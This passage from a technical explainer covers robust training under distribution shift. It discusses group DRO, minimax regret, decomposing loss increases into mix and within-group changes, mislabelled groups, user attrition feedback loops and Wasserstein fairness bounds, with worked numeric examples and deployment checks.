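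Kim and colleagues also tried a χ² version with TabPFN. In their version, α = 1 gives the ordinary average loss, and lower values allow larger shifts. Worst-group accuracy was 47.3% at α = 1, 47.2% at 0.6 and 37.8% at 0.4. The 0.4 setting is very cautious. Under their definition it allows a χ² of 2 × (1/0.4 − 1)² = 4.5, three times the χ² of a shift that turns a group with a 40% share into the whole population. But the milder setting of 0.6 did not help either. A high loss can have many causes besides membership of a rare group, so training that focuses on high losses may not improve accuracy on the groups that matter.

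### Groups with noisy labels

Wrong or unpredictable labels are one such cause, and they can also mislead training with known groups. Suppose that labels in B are so noisy that no classifier can have a loss below 0.25 there, while the lowest possible loss on A is 0.05. The developers have two candidates:

| Classifier | Loss on A | Loss on B | Excess over lowest possible, A | Excess over lowest possible, B |
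|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Group DRO selects the second classifier because its highest group loss is lower. The second classifier's loss is 0.14 higher than the first's on A and 0.02 lower on B, where little improvement is possible.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose using the excess loss instead, which they call regret. For each population that developers want to guard against, regret is the classifier's loss minus the lowest loss that any available classifier could have there. The objective is to

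minimise, over classifiers, the highest regret in any of the populations.

The highest regret is 0.03 for the first classifier and 0.15 for the second, so this objective prefers the first.

Agarwal and Zhang prove that the two objectives can differ substantially. In their example, a single number f must predict an outcome that is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. The populations have values of μ from 0.5 to 1. The best prediction for a given population is μ, and the regret of any other is (f − μ)². Minimising the worst loss gives f = 0.5, which is the best prediction only when μ = 0.5 and has a regret of 0.25 when μ = 1. Minimising the worst regret gives f = 0.75, which has a regret of at most 0.0625.

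The training procedure resembles Group DRO. Developers first train a separate classifier for each population to estimate the lowest possible loss, then increase each population's weight according to its regret instead of its loss. If a group is small, its classifier may memorise the training cases and appear to have a loss of zero. The estimated regret then equals the ordinary loss, so it no longer corrects for noise. Measuring the separate classifiers on held-out cases would reduce this problem. The main text of Agarwal and Zhang's paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it does not show how well the method works on real data.

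Minimising the highest regret can also lead to a poor choice. In another of their examples, with one small value filled in, three classifiers have losses of 0, 0.50 and 0.51 in one population and 1, 0.90 and 0.40 in another. Their highest regrets are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.51, so minimax regret selects the second classifier. Minimising the worst loss would select the third, which is almost as good as the second in the first population and far better in the other.

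The final bound must use loss rather than regret, because the mistakes that no classifier could avoid still affect a hospital. Limits on the groups' shares already reduce the problem of noisy groups. If B's share is at most 0.4, the first classifier in the table has a bound of 0.148 and the second has a bound of 0.224, so minimising the bound would also select the first.

### Recalculating the bound after training

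An objective that falls on the training data may not fall on new data. Khani and colleagues found that, on German Credit, penalizing loss variance substantially reduced the coarse loss variance in the test data, but penalizing coarse loss variance itself did not. Developers should therefore recalculate the whole bound on held-out cases, including the margins for sampling error, and compare it with the bound for the classifier they would otherwise use.

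The recalculation should use the loss that matters in practice, which is often zero-one loss even if training used log loss. It should also use the real groups. Kim and colleagues chose among versions of their model by accuracy on inferred groups in the validation data, but this did not prevent the decline in Massachusetts.

The held-out cases must be separate from any data used to choose λ, select a version or refit part of the model. Developers can compare several finished classifiers on the same held-out cases by dividing the error probability among them, and then choose the one with the lowest bound. In the earlier example with 8,000 cases from A and 2,000 from B, when B's share grows to 0.447, the single margin is 0.014 for one classifier and 0.020 for 20 classifiers, each with an error probability of 0.05/20.

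## Shifts that the bound does not cover

Developers can learn from held-out source cases how well a classifier does on each group, but not whether the groups will stay the same after deployment, so even a correctly calculated bound can fail. The table lists five ways this can happen and what developers would see in the deployment data.

| What happens | What developers see | Data they need |
|---|---|---|
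| Cases or labels change within a group | The group's loss changes | True labels and group labels |
| A group is absent from the source data | Cases unlike any in the source data | Inputs only |
| A group's share leaves the permitted range | The group's count is too high or too low | Group labels |
| Group labels are wrong or missing | Losses of recorded groups change when the mix does | True labels and a check of the group labels |
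| Badly served users leave | A group shrinks, sometimes while the average loss falls | Group labels over time |

### Splitting an observed rise

Suppose that group B's share rises from 0.2 to 0.4, as in the two-group example, but the group losses also rise, from 0.10 to 0.12 for A and from 0.30 to 0.38 for B. The average loss is then 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.38 = 0.224. This exceeds the MWLD bound of 0.212, even though B's new share is below the 0.447 that the bound allows.

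Once developers have labelled cases from the deployment population, they can split the rise of 0.084 into two parts:

part due to shares = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × old loss

part due to within-group change = sum over groups of new share × (new loss − old loss).

The change in shares raises the loss by 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.040, and the change within groups raises it by 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.044. The bound on the rise was 0.072, so it would have held if only the shares had changed.

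The split depends on which losses and shares we hold fixed. With the new losses in the first formula and the old shares in the second, the parts are 0.052 and 0.032. Each part differs by 0.012 between the two versions because B's share and loss both rose. The old losses are the right choice for checking a bound, because developers calculated the bound from them. For other purposes we could average the two versions, which gives 0.046 and 0.038. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among its causes. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) lists it among the methods for explaining a drop in performance.

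Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure within-group change on a "shared" population, in which a kind of case is common only if it is common in both real ones. If a group's old and new shares are p and q, its share of this population is proportional to pq / (p + q), which gives 0.72 for A and 0.28 for B. The rise then has three parts:

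- moving from the source mix to the shared mix, at the old losses: 0.016
- replacing the old losses with the new ones, at the shared mix: 0.037
- moving from the shared mix to the deployment mix, at the new losses: 0.031.

This version also works when a group is absent from the source data. Suppose that 10% of deployment cases belong to a new group with a loss of 0.50, and the rest match the source population. The average loss rises from 0.14 to 0.176. The simpler formulas don't apply, because the new group has no loss in the source data. In this version, the shared population contains only A and B, in their old proportions, so the first two parts are zero and the third is 0.036. A large third part therefore suggests that the classifier does badly on cases that were rare or absent in the source data.

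When there are too many kinds of case to count, Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to predict which population a case came from. They give the most weight to cases from each population that could plausibly have come from the other.

One test of the method used US census data and a model that predicts whether a person has a job. Trained only on people aged 25 or under, the model was 66% accurate on the general population, and the third part accounted for most of the drop. Training on people of all ages raised the accuracy to 73%. When the training data included older people but still had too many younger ones, the first part was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

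A large within-group part can also mean that developers have missed an attribute. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment using data from West Virginia, without including education as an input. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, and their method attributed much of the drop to a change in the link between inputs and employment. But people in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, it was 70% accurate in Maryland, so some of the apparent change within groups was a change in the mix of education levels.

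Small changes within a group take many labels to detect. With 200 labelled deployment cases from B, the measured loss has a standard error of about 0.034, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.38 is barely detectable. A rise from 0.10 to 0.12 in A would take about 1,500 labelled cases to detect as clearly.

### Groups that are absent, too common or mislabelled

If developers suspect that some deployment cases will belong to unknown groups, they can assume the maximum loss of 1 on those cases. For instance, if the unknown groups make up at most 5% of the population and the bound of 0.212 holds for everyone else, the average loss is at most 0.95 × 0.212 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.251. This assumption loosens the bound considerably, but the only thing developers need to know about the unknown groups is a limit on their total share.

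A share outside the permitted range is easier to handle, because developers can detect it without waiting for true labels. In a sample of 1,000 deployment cases, a group's measured share has a standard error of at most 0.016. Developers who have kept a separate upper limit for each group can then recalculate the bound. With the earlier limits of 0.115 for A and 0.330 for B, the bound for a B share of 0.6 is 0.4 × 0.115 + 0.6 × 0.330 = 0.244.

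Errors in the group labels are harder to notice. Suppose that 10% of people in each group have the wrong group label, and that these errors are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. The people recorded as B then include 0.18 of the population who belong to B and 0.08 who belong to A. Their average loss is (0.18 × 0.30 + 0.08 × 0.10) / 0.26 = 0.238, and the same calculation gives 0.105 for those recorded as A. The measured gap between the groups is 0.133 instead of 0.20. If the developers know from a census that B's true share will be 0.4, they will predict a loss of 0.159 instead of the correct 0.18.

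The recorded groups also violate the fixed-groups assumption, even if the true groups satisfy it. When B's true share doubles, the people recorded as B include a larger fraction of true members, so their loss rises from 0.238 to 0.271. The loss for people recorded as A also rises, from 0.105 to 0.114. An analyst who trusted the recorded groups would conclude that the classifier had become worse on both groups.

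Developers can put cases with no group label in a separate "unknown" group, but the makeup of that group may change too. Bounds based on the full loss variance or on the worst tail of losses avoid this problem because they don't use group labels.

### When badly served users leave

The classifier can change the mix of groups. People who get poor results from a speech recogniser may stop using it, which leaves developers with less data from similar people when they retrain the recogniser.

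Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues model this process in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In each round, every group changes according to the rule

users next round = users now × fraction who stay + newcomers.

The fraction who stay falls as the group's loss rises. Developers then retrain the model on the new set of users.

The mix can change substantially even without retraining. Suppose 800 people from A and 200 from B join each round, and the fraction of each group that leaves per round equals its loss. A group stops growing when departures match arrivals, so A settles at 800 / 0.10 = 8,000 users and B at 200 / 0.30 = 667. B's share falls from 20% to 7.7%, and the average loss falls from 0.14 to 0.115. The bound on the average loss still holds, and the classifier appears to have improved because many of the people it served badly have left.

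Retraining can make even a balanced mix unstable. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a model predicts the same number for two groups of equal size, but the correct value is −1 for one group and 1 for the other. The loss is the squared error, and a fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays. Predicting 0 minimizes the average loss and gives both groups a loss of 1.

If one group is larger than usual by a small fraction ε and the other is smaller by the same fraction, retraining moves the number toward the larger group by ε. This lowers that group's loss by about 2ε and multiplies the fraction of its members who stay by about 1 + 2ε. Since the group also started with a fraction ε more members, the number who stay is about (1 + 3ε)/e times its usual size, compared with the usual 1/e. Each round therefore multiplies the imbalance by 3/e, or about 1.10. Without retraining, the factor would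 be 1/e, or about 0.37, and the imbalance would soon disappear.

If the loss is the absolute error instead, even the slightest imbalance between the groups moves the best number to the larger group's value. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that no rule for how users respond to losses can keep the balanced mix stable in this case.

They also simulated a classification task with two groups that started at the same size. One linear rule was accurate for both groups, but the best linear rule for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. With ordinary retraining, the group that became the minority lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. When training instead minimised the worst-case loss within a χ² limit, accuracy stayed at about 80%, and was still about 75% for a minority that made up 1% of users.

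Hashimoto and colleagues then tested autocomplete for tweets. They used two sets of tweets, one associated with African-American English and the other with Standard American English, and trained ten systems using the two training methods and five mixes of tweets. They asked 1,000 people to retype tweets from one of the sets with the help of one of the systems. Afterwards, each person rated the task from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using such a system.

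The researchers used these answers to simulate how the two groups of users would change over time. For the African-American English group, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the fraction who would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. The other group's results were slightly worse. If the fraction who leave each round falls from 0.30 to 0.15, the same number of new users per round eventually sustains a group twice as large. But nobody in the study left a service, and the participants were retyping other people's tweets, so the results are weak evidence about how fast a real group would shrink.

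Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that a group's share of users stays above a chosen minimum if its loss is low enough in every round. With the numbers for A and B, a loss of at most 0.20 on B keeps B above 10% of users. They note that the general condition is hard to verify in practice. They consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the high-loss cases it protects may not match the demographic groups harmed by past discrimination.

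### How often real shifts are changes of mix

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the method of Cai and colleagues to data on income, health coverage, mobility, road accidents and taxi trips. They examined 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. For most pairs, they attribute the drop mainly to a change in the link between inputs and labels. The share of such pairs is 80% in the paper's introduction and 87.2% in its results section. The table gives examples, including two that the researchers chose to illustrate other kinds of shift.

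| Data and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Part due to a changed link |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
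| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers constructed the shift in the last row by drawing 80% of the source data from younger people and 80% of the target data from older people, all in California. This shift is a tilt, so by the two-group formula, the fall of 11.2 points means that the error rate was about 0.112 / 0.6 = 0.19 higher for older people. A change of mix alone can therefore make a classifier much worse, and developers could have predicted this fall from the source data.

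The other results weigh against applying a bound from one state or city to another. If the groups depend only on inputs and the relationship between inputs and labels changes, the fixed-groups assumption fails. Any drop in performance that isn't due to such a change may still come partly from changes in the mix of inputs within a group, which the bound doesn't cover either.

However, Liu and colleagues looked only at large drops, mostly between places, in data with a limited set of recorded attributes, so the 80% figure does not estimate how often such bounds fail in general. They suspect that unrecorded factors cause many of the changes, as education did in Maryland. If those factors were recorded, some of the changes might count as changes of mix. They also expect changes that the bound does not cover to be rarer for images and text, where the input usually contains most of the information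 needed to choose the label.

It is also unclear whether changes over time are safer than moves between places. In the public health coverage data, the shift from 2010 to 2017 was mostly a change in the inputs, but in Chen and colleagues' census data on income, changes over time looked more like label shift. Developers should therefore check their own data rather than rely on either pattern.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (August 2025), a larger version of the study by the same four researchers, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs of populations. Changed links were again the most common kind of shift, and robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of model and its settings mattered more than the choice or size of the set of shifts that a robust method guarded against. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which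 tests methods on 7,650 shifts between places, the source data may provide little information about the new population when the link changes.

### Language models and changing prompts

A language model's users and their prompts also change over time. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied the effects in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework they call LENS. They used WildChat, a collection of about a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024.

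The researchers set up 192 comparisons, 64 between time periods, 56 between groups of users and 72 between places. They grouped users by how early they started using the service and how many prompts they sent. For each comparison, they fine-tuned one model on prompts from one dataset and an "oracle" model on prompts from the dataset used for testing. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They repeated this with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which required training 81 models on the shifted data.

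| Shift | Similarity of prompts | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Similarity here is measured by a score called MAUVE, which was 0.96 for random samples from the whole collection. On average, the models lost to the oracle in 73% of comparisons. A model can lose most comparisons by a small margin, so this does not mean that performance fell by 73%. The rate also does not take into account the models' performance on their own source population.

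The score also predicted the harm poorly. Prompts from different user groups were far more alike than prompts from different places, but the models lost almost equally often under both kinds of shift. For shifts over time, the two models were bound to be more alike because the oracle's training period included the other model's. Among the comparisons over time, both the shift and the rate of losing grew with the gap between training and testing.

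LENS does not isolate changes of mix. In the comparisons between user groups and between places, Seegmiller and Preum replaced one group entirely with another, so the training data contained no one from the test group. Over time, the mix of users and each user's behaviour could change together. They note that they did not study explicit mixtures. To test a bound like those above, they could measure a fixed model's loss on each group, vary the groups' shares and then check whether each group's loss stayed the same in later months.

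### Guarantees that let cases move

Some of the earlier bounds already allow for within-group change. In the example with a loss of 0.224, right and wrong answers in the first group change from 0.72 and 0.08 of all cases to 0.528 and 0.072. In the second group, they change from 0.14 and 0.06 to 0.248 and 0.152. If nothing else changes, χ² is 0.276. The bound from the full loss variance was 0.354 for a χ² of up to 0.382, so it covers this change, though it is well above the actual loss.

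The χ² divergence is infinite if new cases have no exact counterparts in the source population, even when the difference is tiny. This happens, for example, when a hospital buys a scanner that makes every image slightly brighter.

The Wasserstein distance handles this by measuring how far cases have to move to turn one population into the other. In its simplest form, it is the smallest average distance they could move to do so. A Wasserstein bound covers every population within a chosen distance δ of the source.

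Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use this distance to limit fairness gaps. They trust the recorded groups and true labels, so they assign an infinite cost to changing either. They prove that every combination of group and label then keeps exactly the same share of the population. Their guarantee covers changes to inputs within these combinations but not changes in the mix, so it can't replace a bound on a tilt.

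In one version, every case can move by at most δ, so only cases within δ of the decision boundary can change outcome. Suppose a lender approves 50% of men and 20% of women. If 4% of men are rejected but within δ of approval, and 3% of women are approved but within δ of rejection, the gap in approval rates can grow from 30 percentage points to at most 37.

Other versions limit the average movement (or the average of a power of it) instead. Finding the worst case is then another knapsack problem, in which a program first moves the cases that change the gap most relative to how much of the limit they use. Members of small groups come early because each has a large effect on the group's approval rate.

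The guarantee is looser for small groups. A simple form of it limits the increase in the gap to the fraction of all cases within δ of the boundary, divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If 1% of cases are that close, the limit is 0.02 for two equal groups but 0.20 if the smaller group's share is 5%.

Developers also have to choose δ, which means deciding how large a change in income counts as the same distance as a one-year change in age. They need reliable group labels and each case's distance from the decision boundary, which is difficult to calculate for complex models. The guarantee for finite samples holds only above a certain sample size, which depends on constants whose values the theorem doesn't give.

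Ehyaei and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly training a classifier on samples of 1,000 records from a credit application dataset. The worst-case gap usually exceeded the true gap, as intended. But they calculated the true gap from the full dataset they had sampled from, so the experiment tested protection against sampling error, not against a real shift.

We can apply the same reasoning to zero-one loss and combine it with a change in the groups' shares. Suppose that 5% of A's cases and 10% of B's are classified correctly but lie within δ of the boundary. If every case moves by at most δ and keeps its true label, the group losses rise by at most 0.05 and 0.10, to at most 0.15 and 0.40. If B's share is 0.4, the average loss is at most 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.25. This limit covers small movements and the new shares together, but not a change in how common each label is within a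 group.

### Checks before and during deployment

Before relying on a bound, developers should make four checks:

1. **Compare group losses in past data.** They can treat one year or site as the source and another as the deployment population, then split the change in loss. If group losses have risen by as much as 0.08 in such comparisons, adding 0.08 to the bound covers another rise of that size. For B's share of 0.4, this gives 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, which is above the loss of 0.224 in the example.
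2. **Look for missing groups.** Even unlabelled cases from the deployment population help. A random sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group with a share of 0.5%.
3. **Find the share at which the loss becomes unacceptable.** If a hospital will accept a loss of at most 0.20, the upper limits of 0.115 for A and 0.330 for B put this point at a share of about 0.395 for B.
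4. **Verify some group labels.** A random sample is enough to estimate how many are wrong.

Anyone deploying the classifier should track the number of users in each group as well as each group's share, since a falling count may be the only sign that people it serves badly are leaving. They should also obtain true labels for a random sample from every group, because the labels collected in normal operation may be unrepresentative. For example, a bank learns about repayment only from people who received a loan.

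Monitoring the overall loss is not enough, because performance can decline for one kind of patient while overall performance stays the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a test that can detect such a decline, though detecting gradual declines in small groups remains an open problem. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method that searches for the affected subgroup and tests whether its inputs changed or the relationship between its inputs and outcomes did.

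Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Developers can divide the error probability among the planned tests or use a method that stays valid however often they test.

When the loss rises, separating the effect of changed group shares from the effect of changes within groups helps developers choose a response. If the shares caused the rise, they can recalculate the bound with a new range or reweight the training data. If cases have changed within a group, they need new labelled data from that group or a missing attribute that explains the change. They should also stop using the old bound until they have measured the group losses again.
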